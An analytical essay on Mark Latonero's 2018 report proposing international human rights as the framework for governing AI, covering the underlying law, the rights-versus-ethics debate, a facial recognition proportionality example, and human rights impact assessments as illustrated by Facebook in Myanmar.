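# Mark Latonero's 2018 Report on Governing AI Through Human Rights

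## What the 2018 report argues

*Governing Artificial Intelligence: Upholding Human Rights & Dignity* is a report by the researcher Mark Latonero on using international human rights to guide how people build and govern artificial intelligence (AI). Data & Society, an independent nonprofit research institute in New York, published it on 10 October 2018. Latonero argues that human rights, which states have already agreed on, can serve as a "North Star" to guide companies and governments. He wrote for technology companies, governments, civil society groups, academics and the United Nations. Much of the report is a primer in which he recasts recent AI controversies as questions about rights and surveys what each of these groups had done so far.

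### Author and origins

Latonero was then a senior researcher on human rights at Data & Society. According to the institute's biography page, *Mark Latonero*, he led a research programme on technology and human trafficking at the University of Southern California, consulted for the UN human rights office, and did field research in more than 12 countries. He later became senior policy advisor for AI at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency. MeriTalk reported that in early 2023 he became deputy director of the National AI Initiative Office in the White House science office. In April 2024 the US Commerce Secretary named him head of international engagement at the US AI Safety Institute, according to NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*.

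On 26 and 27 April 2018, less than six months before the report came out, Latonero held a workshop on AI and human rights at Data & Society. Participants came from large technology companies, civil society, universities, governments and international organisations. The digital rights group Access Now took part, and its report *Human Rights in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, with Andersen as lead author, quotes the workshop's aim, which was "to consider the value of human rights in the AI space" and to get the different sectors working together.

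That value was in doubt at the time. Van Veen and Cath (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post on the workshop's central question, described human rights as peripheral to the debate on AI's social effects and set out why many people in the field saw no use for them. Skeptics thought that criminal law and safety regulation might deal with the harms well enough, that human rights norms were too vague for a technical subject, and that the courts and committees applying them were too slow for a fast-moving one. Some AI researchers also regarded poverty and inequality as matters for states. Van Veen and Cath answered that AI shifts power towards states and corporations, and that human rights give weaker parties a language and procedures for contesting what stronger ones do. They thought it too formalistic to answer that human rights apply because they are in the treaties.

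Latonero was one of several people making this case in 2018. In May, Access Now and its partners published the Toronto Declaration on equality and nondiscrimination in machine learning. David Kaye, then the UN's independent expert on freedom of expression, wrote a report on AI for the General Assembly. The Council of Europe's *In the era of artificial intelligence* urged states to make sure the private sector, which designs and builds most AI, upholds human rights standards. Most other writing on the harms of AI focused on ethics and paid "scant attention" to human rights, in the words of Access Now's *Human rights matter in the AI debate*.

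### The law behind the argument

Modern human rights law begins with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the UN General Assembly adopted in December 1948. The Declaration is a resolution, not a treaty, so it did not itself bind any state, although many lawyers now regard parts of it as custom, meaning practice that states follow because they accept it as law. In 1966 the General Assembly adopted two treaties that made the Declaration's contents binding on the states that join them. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights covers rights such as fair trial, privacy, expression and voting, which a state must respect as soon as the treaty takes effect for it. The International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights covers rights such as work, health and education, which states must realise progressively, as far as their resources allow.

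Every state is party to at least some of the core human rights treaties, as Kate Jones notes in a 2023 paper for Chatham House, the London policy institute. But when Latonero wrote, the two leading countries in AI had each ratified only one of the two covenants. The United States ratified the covenant on civil and political rights in 1992, and China ratified the covenant on economic, social and cultural rights in 2001.

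The covenants bind only the states that consent to them. Google cannot ratify a covenant, and the UN committee that oversees one cannot hear a complaint against Google. The covenants reach companies indirectly, because a state must protect people from abuse by others as well as respect rights in its own conduct. In practice, states provide this protection through privacy statutes, discrimination law, regulators and courts. Where a state has passed no such laws, a person harmed by a company's software may have a claim against the state but not the company.

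Private companies build most AI, so this gap matters a good deal for Latonero's proposal. The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed unanimously in 2011, go some way to fill it. They have three pillars:

- States have a duty to protect people against human rights abuses by businesses.
- Companies have a responsibility to respect human rights wherever they operate. They meet it largely through human rights due diligence, the continuing process by which a company finds, prevents and answers for its effects on people's rights.
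- Victims should have access to a remedy, through the courts or through some other complaints procedure.

The Guiding Principles deliberately give states a "duty" and companies a "responsibility." They create no new obligations in international law, and a company that ignores them faces a legal penalty only where national law requires due diligence, as France's has since 2017.

Few rights are absolute. A state may limit most of them if the limit has a basis in law, serves a legitimate aim, and is necessary and proportionate to that aim. This proportionality test is important for AI because it bears on the complaint about vagueness. Chatham House gives the example of the right of peaceful assembly. The UN Human Rights Committee, which oversees the civil and political covenant, asks whether a state has interfered with the right, then whether the interference was lawful, then whether it was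 necessary for and proportionate to one of the aims the covenant allows, such as public safety. Jones applies the same reasoning to facial recognition. In her reading, human rights law counts against systems that capture and keep the faces of whole crowds, but it does not forbid a constrained system for which there are good security reasons. People can still disagree, especially over what is "necessary", but an engineer or an official can at least work through the questions in order.

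### How the argument runs

Latonero starts from the premise that if AI is to benefit the common good, its design and deployment should "at the very least" avoid harm to fundamental human values. He states this in the executive summary, which the blog post *AI and Human Rights* (2018) reproduces, but does not defend it there. It hardly needs a defense, since almost nobody in the debate held the opposite. The premise is also weak, because a company could satisfy it with a product that benefits no one.

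The argument depends mostly on the next sentence, "International human rights provide a robust and global formulation of those values." Latonero asserts this more than he argues for it. The word "global" has fair support. As Chatham House recounts, agreement on the Declaration and the covenants took worldwide canvassing, negotiation and political compromise, and governments on every continent know the core treaties, though Jones concedes that the universality of human rights is more contested than it used to be. But even full agreement on a list of values would not make the list complete, and the drafters of the 1948 Declaration and the 1966 covenants did not have software in mind. Latonero allows for this by calling human rights a powerful tool against "an important class of risks and harms", a narrower claim than the image of a North Star suggests.

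Latonero concludes that a frame based on human rights could give AI developers "aspirational, normative, and legal guidance" for upholding the dignity and worth of every individual, regardless of country or jurisdiction. His premises support some of these kinds of guidance better than others. Anyone who shares the values can take human rights as an aspiration. Human rights also give outsiders a standard for judging conduct. That standard applies across borders because, under the Guiding Principles, a company's responsibility extends to everyone its operations affect, in any country.

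Legal guidance is the least secure part. Developers can look up what the law requires in countries with strong privacy and discrimination law, but elsewhere they find a treaty that is not addressed to them. Even where the law plainly applies, its content can be uncertain. Lane, in *Clarifying Human Rights Standards Through Artificial Intelligence Initiatives*, compared international, regional and national initiatives and concluded that many had made human rights law on AI more certain, but that further clarification was "badly needed", especially on the responsibilities of private businesses that develop AI. This does not refute Latonero, who wrote only that a human rights frame "could" provide such guidance, but it suggests that in 2018 the legal part was closer to a programme of work than to a resource developers could use.

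### Five rights and the controversies of 2018

Latonero sets out to show that AI was already harming people's rights. According to Digital Watch's *Human dignity and inclusive society in practice* (2019), he said at a conference in May 2019 that it was a mistake to expect the risks of AI only in the future. He pointed to its use in credit decisions, jail sentences and job applications, where an error can alter a person's life.

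Latonero starts from five areas of human rights: nondiscrimination, equality, political participation, privacy and freedom of expression. He connects each to several recent controversies, although he names none in the executive summary. In *Let's begin with better regulation*, the AI Now Institute (2018) compiled its own list of the year's scandals, including Facebook's possible part in inciting ethnic cleansing in Myanmar, the consultancy Cambridge Analytica's attempt to manipulate elections, and a censored search engine that Google was secretly building for China.

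Nondiscrimination and equality are closely related in law. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights obliges a state to secure its rights to everyone without distinction of race, sex, religion or similar status, and it separately guarantees equality before the law and equal protection by it. AI affects both mainly through machine learning, in which a program derives a rule for making decisions from past data. Andersen gives the example of a system that recommends applicants to a top university. If developers train it on past admissions, it is likely to favour upper-class men, because the university did. Leaving race out of the data does not solve the problem, since income, education or postal code can stand in for it. Human rights law can apply even if nobody intends to discriminate, because the Human Rights Committee interprets discrimination to include rules with a discriminatory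 effect as well as those with a discriminatory purpose.

The right to political participation is harder to apply. The covenant guarantees citizens a vote in genuine elections that express the free will of the electors, and its drafters had in mind states that rig ballots or exclude voters. A firm that profiles voters and sends them individually tailored messages does neither. To bring a case like Cambridge Analytica under this right, a lawyer has to argue that large-scale manipulation makes the voters' will less free and that the state failed in its duty to protect them from it. Both points are arguable, but the covenant's text doesn't settle them.

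Privacy law has traditionally protected what people keep to themselves, and the covenant forbids arbitrary or unlawful interference with privacy. But automated analysis can infer what a person never disclosed. Andersen writes that data about communications, such as who contacted whom and from where, may reveal more than the messages themselves. It may show a person's medical condition, sexual orientation or political views, or the movements of everyone around a demonstration.

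Freedom of expression in the covenant includes the freedom to seek, receive and impart information, so a search engine that hides results on a government's orders interferes with the rights of people who have never published anything. Kaye, in *Promotion and protection of the right to freedom of opinion and expression*, treated expression together with privacy and nondiscrimination when he examined AI in the information environment. These rights overlap in practice. For example, software that removes posts from a social network may need to analyse everyone's messages, and it may make more mistakes with a minority's dialect.

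Latonero writes of AI systems "already violating" fundamental rights. This is legally imprecise, because a system has no legal duties and only a state can commit a violation under the covenants. In most of the 2018 scandals, it would be more exact to say that a company's product harmed people's enjoyment of a right, and that a government may have broken its obligations by letting this happen. This distinction determines whom a victim can sue.

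The selection is also one-sided, since all five areas come from the civil and political covenant, though equality and nondiscrimination apply to economic and social rights too. At the time of the workshop, van Veen and Cath wanted the debate to move beyond privacy and expression to education, health and work, and to the effects of AI on the most marginalised people in every country. *The Toronto Declaration: Protecting the right to equality and non-discrimination in machine learning systems* concentrates on equality but adds that machine learning can undermine economic, social and cultural rights. Latonero calls his five areas "initial examples", so the omission limits the report's coverage but is not a flaw in its method.

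### Designing for people with disabilities

As an example of progress, Latonero writes that designers who anticipate how a system could harm people with disabilities can end up building one that protects and promotes their rights. A speech recognition tool trained only on typical speech, for instance, will fail many people with speech impairments. If its designers consider those users at the outset and collect recordings from them, the tool may let them write messages or control devices at home by voice.

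The law supports this way of working unusually well. The UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities (2006) requires states to promote accessible information technology at an early stage of its design, to keep the cost of accessibility to a minimum. Here human rights do provide something like a design brief. Disability may be a favourable case, though, because the users and their needs are fairly easy to identify, and making a product more accessible usually doesn't disadvantage other users. A platform that has to weigh one person's freedom of expression against another's privacy can't so easily help one without harming the other.

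### The limits that Latonero concedes

Latonero writes in the executive summary that "human rights cannot address all the present and unforeseen concerns pertaining to AI," but he does not list there the concerns they cannot address. One such concern may be harm to groups. Human rights mostly belong to individuals, while AI systems often sort people into categories that no member chose or knows about. Some academics and policymakers have proposed a collective interest in how data is handled, to replace or supplement the individual right to privacy. Chatham House rejects this proposal, arguing that the existing right, together with the ban on discrimination, can evolve to cover such cases. That is plausible for a group that suffers discrimination, but less obviously so where the harm to each member is too small for anyone to bring a claim.

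Latonero also asks legal scholars to examine the tradeoffs between rights when an AI system brings them into conflict, and social scientists to study how AI affects human rights in practice. He makes recommendations to companies, governments and the UN, but writes that human rights principles "were not written as technical specifications", so lawyers, policymakers, social scientists and engineers will have to work out together what the principles mean for a business model or a product.

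## Human rights or ethics as the standard for AI

In 2018 most organisations that wanted a standard for AI wrote their own ethics principles. In a book published early that year, Microsoft promised to follow six: fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency, and accountability. Other companies, governments and expert groups issued similar voluntary statements of values. Few of them started from human rights law. Chatham House writes that many sets of principles do not mention human rights at all, and that only about 15 percent of those that do use them as a framework. Others include human rights as one value among several, as in UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI, which lists them first.

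Latonero therefore recommended human rights to people who thought they already had a standard. The debate since then has mostly been about what human rights would add to that standard and what they would leave out.

### The case for human rights

Van Veen and Cath ask companies with ethics principles when exactly a company's behaviour is "unfair" and who decides that it has broken its own principle. Microsoft proposed an internal committee of senior officials to oversee its principles. Outside bodies, including courts, have spent decades deciding what counts as a human rights violation and what the victim should receive.

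*Governance with teeth* (2019), by the freedom of expression organisation ARTICLE 19, collects evidence that principles without outside enforcement change little. It recounts that Google published AI principles after employees objected to Project Maven, its work for the US military on drone targeting, but did not disclose how far the principles affected its decisions. Google later appointed an ethics board and dissolved it within days, after protests over some of the members. The report also cites a study by McNamara and colleagues, who told software engineers to consider a professional code of ethics and found that it had no observed effect on their work. The study is good evidence against relying on a code alone, but not evidence for using human rights instead, since engineers told to consider the Universal Declaration might have done no better.

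ARTICLE 19 wants developers to identify "rights holders" and "duty bearers" for each system, so that anyone harmed knows who is accountable. It calls this approach binding, which is right for states but overstated for companies, because the UN Guiding Principles create no legal duties. Where no statute applies, a company's commitment to human rights is nearly as voluntary as its commitment to fairness.

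Another argument for using human rights as the standard is their breadth. In *Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, Donahoe and Metzger (2019) match articles of the Universal Declaration to common worries about AI. They connect the right to life with autonomous weapons, the rights to a remedy and due process with opaque decisions, and the rights to work and to an adequate standard of living with automation. These matches show that the Declaration covers most of the subject, though the right to work does not specify which jobs a government should let companies automate.

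Donahoe, a former US ambassador to the UN Human Rights Council, and Metzger also argue that if governments negotiated a new global framework for AI today, they would probably agree on weaker commitments to human dignity than the ones they already have. This political argument seems to me more important than the list of articles. Chatham House compares AI ethics today with human rights in the 1940s, when the phrase had wide support but no agreed meaning, and sees no evidence that a second round of negotiations would be easier.

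### The case for ethics

Defenders of ethics agree that companies must obey the law, but they don't think this is enough. In *AI4People*, Floridi, Cowls and colleagues (2018) compare legal compliance to playing a game by the rules, and ethics to playing it well. In their view, an organisation that takes ethics seriously can find uses of AI that people will welcome and drop lawful projects that the public would reject. They also consider the underuse of AI harmful. If fear or clumsy regulation keeps hospitals from adopting a good diagnostic tool, patients miss out on better diagnoses, although it may be hard to say who has violated their rights.

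Floridi and his coauthors built their framework from six earlier documents containing 47 principles. They found that four principles from medical ethics covered most of these: beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (avoiding harm), autonomy and justice. They added "explicability", meaning that people can find out how a system works and who is responsible for it.

The six documents overlap partly because they use the same words for different things. Under justice, Floridi and colleagues found three aims: correcting past wrongs such as discrimination, sharing the benefits of AI, and preventing new harms such as damage to social insurance. A company could pursue one of these, neglect the other two, and still claim to be just. Floridi and colleagues did not expect principles to be enough, and their 20 recommendations include a redress process for people harmed by AI and an EU oversight agency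 similar to the European medicines regulator.

In *AI & Global Governance*, Canca (2019), a philosopher who directs the AI Ethics Lab, argues more directly against replacing ethics with rights. She argues that people agree on the Universal Declaration because it is general, and that they also agree on ethics at this level. Almost everyone values health, education and justice, but the hard questions begin when such values conflict.

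Canca's example is a diagnostic AI tool that engineers can build only with patients' records. The tool would serve the right to life, but collecting the records would intrude on privacy. If engineers can fully protect the data, the tool is acceptable under every theory. If they can't, she thinks the Declaration offers no guidance, whereas ethical theories at least offer a way to continue. A utilitarian would seek the arrangement that does the least harm overall. A Kantian would ask whether the patients had consented, and what privacy means for records without names. Theorists of social justice would look at which parts of society gain and lose.

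Canca criticizes the Declaration, which is easier to criticize than human rights law as a whole. The Declaration has only a short general clause on limiting rights, and the detailed rules are in later treaties, statutes and court decisions. These rules can settle a case like hers. Chatham House gives the example of a UK health trust that shared the data of 1.6 million patients with Google's DeepMind without adequate consent. This breached data protection rules, however useful the software might have been. But legislators first had to weigh privacy against better medicine to decide how strict the consent rules should be, and Canca's argument holds for that decision. The Harvard philosopher Risse similarly warns that human rights only "sound like the escape hatch" from unresolved philosophical questions about AI.

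### Latonero's position

Latonero does not reject ethics. He asks academics to examine the value and limitations of human rights law, and how it interacts with human dignity approaches, humanitarian law and ethics. Each of these raises a different problem:

- Many writers regard dignity as the reason people have rights. A practice may therefore seem degrading even if no listed right clearly forbids it, such as leaving the care of a lonely patient entirely to a robot.
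- Humanitarian law governs armed conflict. It allows soldiers to kill enemy fighters, and to cause some civilian deaths if these are not excessive compared with the military advantage. Human rights law allows police to kill only where this is strictly necessary to protect life. A targeting system could be lawful in a war and unlawful in a city at peace.
- Ethics applies where the law is silent, and also where the law permits something that a company still ought not to do.

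Most of the rights advocates hold a similar view. ARTICLE 19 treats human rights as a minimum and accepts that ethical principles can set higher goals, and Chatham House calls human rights "necessary but not sufficient". *AI for humanitarian action*, which draws on expert consultations in several parts of the world, also treats human rights law as the baseline. *Artificial Intelligence Needs Human Rights*, from the Berlin think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, takes a harder line than Latonero and would give leadership to those who develop legal obligations rather than those who write more ethical guidelines.

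According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Research summary* (2020) of a paper by the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha, she thinks human rights can guide AI governance but cannot supply its specific rules. Legislators therefore need to turn broad principles, which adapt to new cases, into rules that give developers definite answers. She regards the European Commission's expert guidelines on trustworthy AI, which start from fundamental rights and set out four ethical principles and seven requirements, as a successful use of rights. OpenGlobalRights' *Why do emerging AI guidelines emphasize "ethics" over human rights?* treats the same guidelines as a missed opportunity, because the requirements sometimes echo human rights but have little settled meaning.

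Some of the movement since then has come from the ethics side. Floridi, who chaired the AI4People committee, now argues that non-binding AI principles can harm the people most at risk, because the appearance of governance reduces the pressure for real regulation. He is writing about soft law in general, so his warning would apply to a non-binding declaration on human rights as well as to a company's ethics principles.

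### Whether rights are more definite than "fairness"

OpenGlobalRights points out that Google, in its AI principles, concedes that the line between fair and unfair bias differs across cultures and societies. Chatham House quotes the lawyer Philip Alston as saying that with ethics "it's mine against yours", because each company defines fairness for itself. Discrimination law provides a more specific standard, treating a rule that disadvantages a protected group as indirect discrimination unless the rule has an objective justification. Carnegie Council's *Human Rights Should be at the Heart of AI and Technology Governance* criticizes AI ethicists for debating when fairness requires equal treatment as if courts had never considered the question.

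One can reply that "privacy" is no more precise than "fairness", since someone has to decide which interferences with privacy are "arbitrary". Police use of live facial recognition is a useful test of how much human rights law adds to ethics.

In live facial recognition, cameras film people in a public place, and software turns each face into a set of numbers and compares it with the faces on a watchlist. An officer gets an alert if the match is close enough. Suppose that police scan 50,000 people in a month, that ten of them are on the watchlist, and that the software finds eight of the ten. Suppose also that it wrongly flags one in every 1,000 of the others. The police then get about 50 false alerts, and only eight of their 58 alerts are correct. (These numbers are invented.)

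A company with a fairness principle would probably check whether the software makes mistakes equally often for every racial group. According to ARTICLE 19, campaigners pressed IBM and Amazon for this kind of equal accuracy. If the rate of false alerts is one in 1,000 for both black and white people, the software passes. But if the police put most of their cameras in mainly black districts, and 40,000 of the 50,000 people they scan are black, about 40 of the 50 false alerts will still fall on black people. The company can call this fair because the error rates are equal, while a resident can object to where the cameras are. The principle doesn't settle that disagreement, or whether the police should be scanning crowds at all.

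Under human rights law, the scan interferes with the privacy of all 50,000 people, including those whom the software never flags. The police have to justify this in four steps:

1. **The limit must be set by law.** Public rules must say who can go on the watchlist, where police may use the cameras and how long they may keep the images. If officers decide these things as they go along, the operation fails here, however accurate the software is.
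2. **It must serve a legitimate aim.** Finding people wanted for violent crimes qualifies. Identifying peaceful protesters in order to frighten them away does not. Most operations will pass, because public safety is a broad aim.
3. **It must be necessary.** The police have to show that a less intrusive method would not work. If they know where a suspect lives, they have little reason to scan a shopping street. If they can delete the faces of people who are not on the list at once, they have little reason to keep them.
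4. **It must be proportionate.** The benefit of finding eight wanted people has to justify scanning 50,000 and wrongly flagging about 50.

The placement of the cameras raises a separate question of indirect discrimination. The police would need an objective reason, supported by evidence, for concentrating them in black districts.

In 2020 the English Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had used live facial recognition unlawfully, in a case brought by the civil liberties campaigner Ed Bridges. The force failed the first step of the test because its rules gave officers too much discretion over whom to put on the watchlist and where to use the cameras. The judges also found that the force had not done enough to check the software for racial or sex bias, as British equality law required. They agreed with the police that the use was proportionate.

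The test therefore excludes secret or open-ended schemes and some purposes, and it requires the police to explain why they can't use a milder method. A court can enforce the result. But the test does not settle how much intrusion eight arrests would justify. OpenGlobalRights writes that actions can be "objectively measured" against each term in the test. This is roughly true of the first step but too strong for the last, where two judges could accept the same facts and still disagree. They would be doing the kind of moral reasoning that Canca has in mind. But unlike a company applying its own fairness principle, judges have to give reasons in public and take account of earlier cases, and their decisions can often be appealed.

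### Whether rights are universal or Western

Some critics regard human rights as a Western product that powerful countries impose on others. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute summary, Smuha answers that nations across the world accepted the Universal Declaration. This is not quite enough on its own, because the forty-eight states that voted for the Declaration did so in 1948, when much of Africa and Asia was still under colonial rule. Most of the newly independent states later chose to join the two covenants, which is better evidence of worldwide acceptance.

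AI ethics principles have no history comparable to that of human rights. Chatham House notes that most come from Europe and North America, and from men. Floridi and colleagues describe their framework as a European approach, meant to complement others. Someone who rejects human rights as too Western has little reason to prefer these principles.

Donahoe and Metzger accept that states interpret human rights in vastly different ways. Some of this variation is deliberate. Chatham House explains that European human rights law gives governments no discretion over torture, a little over general bans on protest, and more over whether to punish protesters who intentionally disrupt ordinary life. The same right may therefore permit different uses of a company's product in different countries.

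Legislation can also turn a universal standard into a regional one. The EU's AI Act protects the rights in the EU's Charter, and *Responsible Artificial Intelligence for Earth observation*, a 2026 article, points out that these do not include rights developed in the African, Inter-American and UN systems. The Act is also not meant to cover systems that companies deploy outside the EU. A European firm that used AI on satellite images to guide decisions about land in Kenya might have no duty under the Act to the people living there, though other EU law could require a large firm to consider them.

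### Collective, long-term and catastrophic harms

Human rights protect individuals, and critics say this can harm society. Smuha replies that society gains when its members are free, healthy and well educated, and that most rights already allow limits for the sake of others. Her reply works for many conflicts between one person and the public, but less well for harms to beings who cannot bring a claim.

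Ethics documents raise some concerns that are hard to address through human rights law. Animals have no rights under the human rights covenants, and people not yet born cannot go to court. Among the six documents that Floridi and colleagues compared, the Montreal Declaration calls for AI to promote the well-being of "all sentient creatures", and a European Commission advisory group wants to preserve a good environment for future generations. The Asilomar Principles of 2017 warn of an AI arms race and self-improving systems, and urge caution about assuming upper limits on future AI.

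Donahoe and Metzger apply the right to life to weapons that move beyond human control. They set aside artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds human reasoning, because it did not exist and might never exist. Human rights law did not require them to exclude it. States have a duty to protect life against foreseeable threats, and in October 2018, the month of Latonero's report, the UN Human Rights Committee named climate change among the most serious threats to the right to life of present and future generations. A lawyer could make a similar argument about AI that escapes human control. The harder part would be persuading a court that the threat is foreseeable when experts disagree widely about its probability.

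Access Now criticises groups that concentrate on the existential risks of AI, many of which it associates with the effective altruism movement, for a "radically utilitarian approach" at odds with human rights. A utilitarian adds up benefits and harms across everyone, often including people not yet born, so a small chance of human extinction can outweigh serious harm to people alive today. Human rights limit this kind of addition. A government that wanted to monitor every AI researcher to prevent a catastrophe would have to justify the monitoring by the same four steps as the police with their cameras. The test would help a court decide whether the monitoring went too far, but it would not determine how large a risk of catastrophe the government could accept.

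## Companies and human rights impact assessments

Latonero wants technology companies to find effective ways to communicate with local civil society groups and researchers, especially where human rights concerns are high, to identify and respond to risks. He also asks companies and researchers to conduct human rights impact assessments (HRIAs) throughout the life of an AI system. An HRIA is a study of how a product, policy or business affects specific rights in international law.

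Consultants developed the human rights impact assessment (HRIA) in industries such as mining and garment manufacturing, and Latonero did not assume it would suit AI. He asked researchers to re-evaluate the method in light of algorithmic impact assessments, which the AI Now Institute had proposed for public agencies in April 2018. Less than four weeks after his report came out, Facebook published an HRIA of its presence in Myanmar. In *Human Rights Impact Assessments for AI*, Latonero and Agarwal (2021) judged it a failure.

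### How an assessment works

The UN Guiding Principles don't prescribe a method for human rights impact assessments. *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018), a study of Facebook in Myanmar by the non-profit Business for Social Responsibility, followed a fairly standard method.

Assessors start with a baseline, the state of human rights in a country before the product arrives or changes. For example, they look at which groups the law protects and whether journalists can publish freely. Then they work out which rights the product could affect. BSR began with the main human rights treaties and ended with seven priorities for Facebook, including security, privacy, freedom of expression and nondiscrimination. Labour and land rights, which often come up in assessments of other companies, were not among them.

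BSR next judges how severe each harm is by asking how many people it could affect, how serious it is for each victim, and whether a remedy could restore the victim's earlier position. A platform can put back a post it deleted by mistake, but it can't undo a killing, so BSR rated incitement to violence as more severe than wrongful deletion. A company should address all the harms it finds, starting with the most severe if it can't address them all at once.

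Assessors also decide how the company is connected to each harm, because this determines what it owes the victims. The Guiding Principles distinguish three kinds of connection (the examples are invented):

| Connection | Example | What the company should do |
|---|---|---|
| It causes the harm | An employer's own software rejects applicants because of their ethnicity | Stop, and help to repair the harm |
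| It contributes to the harm | A firm designs software in a way that makes abuse by its customer more likely | End its contribution, press the customer to stop, and help to repair the harm |
| It is directly linked to the harm | A police force misuses ordinary cloud storage that it rents from the firm | Use its influence to reduce the harm; helping to repair it is optional |

Finally, the assessors recommend action, taking into account how likely each harm is and how much influence the company has over it. The company then has to carry out the recommendations and check whether they work. BSR writes that this is "far more important than the assessment itself".

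### The warnings from Myanmar

Until Myanmar began to open its telecommunications market, about 1 percent of the population used the internet. By 2018 Facebook had around 20 million users in a country of just over 50 million. Most phones came with the app installed, and BSR writes that for most people online, "Facebook is the internet."

The Rohingya, a Muslim minority living mainly in Rakhine State, had by then spent decades without citizenship and under restrictions on movement, marriage, work and education. Latonero and Agarwal describe how military officers, officials and prominent Buddhist monks used Facebook to spread fabricated stories about them. The government posted photographs of dead children and falsely blamed Rohingya attackers. In 2016 and 2017 the military drove the Rohingya out of Rakhine, burning villages, killing and raping. More than 650,000 people fled.

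Facebook already had the kind of channel Latonero recommends. Between 2015 and 2017, civil society leaders from Myanmar travelled to its California headquarters several times and compared Facebook posts to the radio broadcasts that had incited killings in Rwanda. The founder of Phandeeyar, a technology hub in Yangon, said of these warnings, "It couldn't have been presented to them more clearly." BSR dates the first complaints to 2012. In April 2018, civil society groups wrote an open letter to Mark Zuckerberg about messages that spread across the country and led to at least three violent incidents.

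Facebook therefore heard the warnings but did little about them for years. Latonero recommends both identifying and responding to risks, but a better channel for warnings would not have made the company respond. Such channels also take up local groups' time and money. One person told BSR, "At times it feels as if Facebook has outsourced the job to us."

In 2018 a fact-finding mission set up by the UN Human Rights Council recommended prosecuting Myanmar's military for genocide, crimes against humanity and war crimes. It documented Facebook's significant role in spreading hate speech, and called for an independent study of how far the posts had led to violence. It also wanted social media companies to conduct in-depth human rights impact assessments before entering any new market, particularly one with ethnic or religious tensions.

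### What BSR found

BSR carried out its assessment between May and September 2018. Latonero and Agarwal write that Facebook commissioned it after UN investigators had found genocide, but BSR started about three months before the investigators published their report. BSR consulted around 60 people in Myanmar and interviewed Facebook employees. Facebook paid for the work, managed the meetings on one of BSR's two visits and commented on the results, although BSR kept editorial control.

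BSR found that people were using Facebook to incite violence, and that lives were at risk. It concluded that Facebook did not cause or contribute to these security risks and was only "directly linked" to them through the actions of its users. It advised the company to preserve evidence, cooperate with investigators and tell victims about any remedies that became available, but did not recommend that Facebook itself provide one.

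Latonero and Agarwal make two main criticisms. The first is that BSR did not examine the algorithm behind News Feed, the stream of posts that each user sees. The algorithm predicts which posts a user is most likely to read, like, comment on or share, and puts those near the top. This ranking helps Facebook sell advertising, but it can also spread a frightening rumour much further than a dull correction, even though no one at the company chose the rumour.

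BSR's text largely bears this out. It describes News Feed as "algorithmically ranked" but never assesses what the ranking did in Myanmar. In its table of security risks, the danger is that hate speech "may be posted on the Facebook platform, but not discovered and removed", which treats the company's failing as slow deletion. But deleting a post on its second day is too late if the algorithm showed it to a million people on the first. BSR did recommend research into how hate speech spread in Myanmar, but it mostly discusses AI as a tool for finding posts to remove.

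Latonero and Agarwal's other criticism is that BSR does not mention the history of the Rohingya's persecution "at all". This is an overstatement. BSR names the Rohingya twice in its main text, once as a minority denied citizenship and once as a target of hatred on Facebook. It also describes laws that discriminate against Muslims, and a Rakhine regulation that had limited Muslim couples to two children. But it doesn't explain how the Rohingya came to be so vulnerable, and its table on nondiscrimination refers only to ethnic minorities in general. Since the Guiding Principles put the most severe harms first, Latonero and Agarwal are right that an HRIA in Myanmar should have begun with the Rohingya.

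BSR's *Our Human Rights Impact Assessment of Facebook in Myanmar*, a post accompanying the study, explains that the study left out a chapter on the history because the UN, civil society and the media had already documented the situation, and BSR wanted to focus on how Facebook could better protect people in future. That is a fair reason to omit the chapter, but a poor one for ignoring the history when judging Facebook's responsibility, which depends on what the company knew, when it knew it, and what its product did in the meantime.

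Latonero and Agarwal also write, incorrectly, that BSR found no contribution by Facebook to any harm. BSR found that the company contributes to violations of freedom of expression when it removes posts in error. Taken together, BSR's findings oddly make Facebook more responsible for deleting a harmless post than for promoting one that incites a killing. BSR could reach this result only by treating deletion as something Facebook does and ranking as something that merely happens on its platform.

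John Ruggie, the Harvard professor who drafted the Guiding Principles, also disagreed with Facebook's defenders. Ten days after the HRIA came out, he wrote that if a company persistently refuses to change its role in others' promotion of violence, a finding of contribution is "inescapable". BSR is right that nobody fully understands how posts on Facebook related to violence offline. But as Latonero and Agarwal point out, assessors can find that a company contributed to a harm without proving that the company caused it.

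### Facebook's response

Warofka (2018), in *An Independent Assessment of the Human Rights Impact of Facebook in Myanmar*, wrote on Facebook's behalf that the HRIA showed the company had not done enough before 2018, and that Facebook agreed. News outlets took this as an admission of guilt. Opinio Juris' *Human rights impact assessment in Myanmar* (2018) called the HRIA "anodyne" and argued that its findings differed from this account. BSR does mostly attribute the criticism of Facebook's past efforts to its interviewees and to Facebook itself.

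Facebook had hired 99 reviewers who spoke Myanmar's languages. It also said it had found 63 percent of the posts it acted on for hate speech in Myanmar before users reported them, up from 13 percent in late 2017. Detection improved, but the percentage doesn't show how much hate speech remained, because it leaves out posts that neither the company nor its users caught.

According to Latonero and Agarwal, none of Facebook's changes re-examined its AI systems or business model. This is too sweeping about the AI systems. Warofka announced that Facebook would show posts with graphic violence and dehumanising comments to fewer people while staff reviewed them, and that it planned to do the same with posts from people and pages in Myanmar that published sensational material. Both measures change what users see, but they are exceptions to a system that still rewards engagement, so the criticism of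 the business model is still valid.

A policy brief from the Toda Peace Institute found BSR's recommendations helpful but much too late, and noted that Facebook had not carried out all of them nearly a year and a half later. In March 2021 Facebook adopted a corporate human rights policy, which BSR had recommended.

### How to assess an AI system better

Latonero and Agarwal say companies should establish a human rights baseline before they enter a market. They argue that any human rights analysis of Myanmar would have revealed the treatment of the Rohingya and the laws against critics of the government, and marked the country as a "hot spot" where Facebook should reconsider its product and strategy.

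It is not obvious when an online company enters a market. Facebook had no staff or offices in Myanmar, and people could start using it there without the company deciding to expand. The Toda Peace Institute has a more practical rule, which is that a social media company should commission an HRIA as soon as its product becomes available in a country, and at the latest before it becomes mainstream. A company with users in nearly 200 countries would probably have to start with the most dangerous ones.

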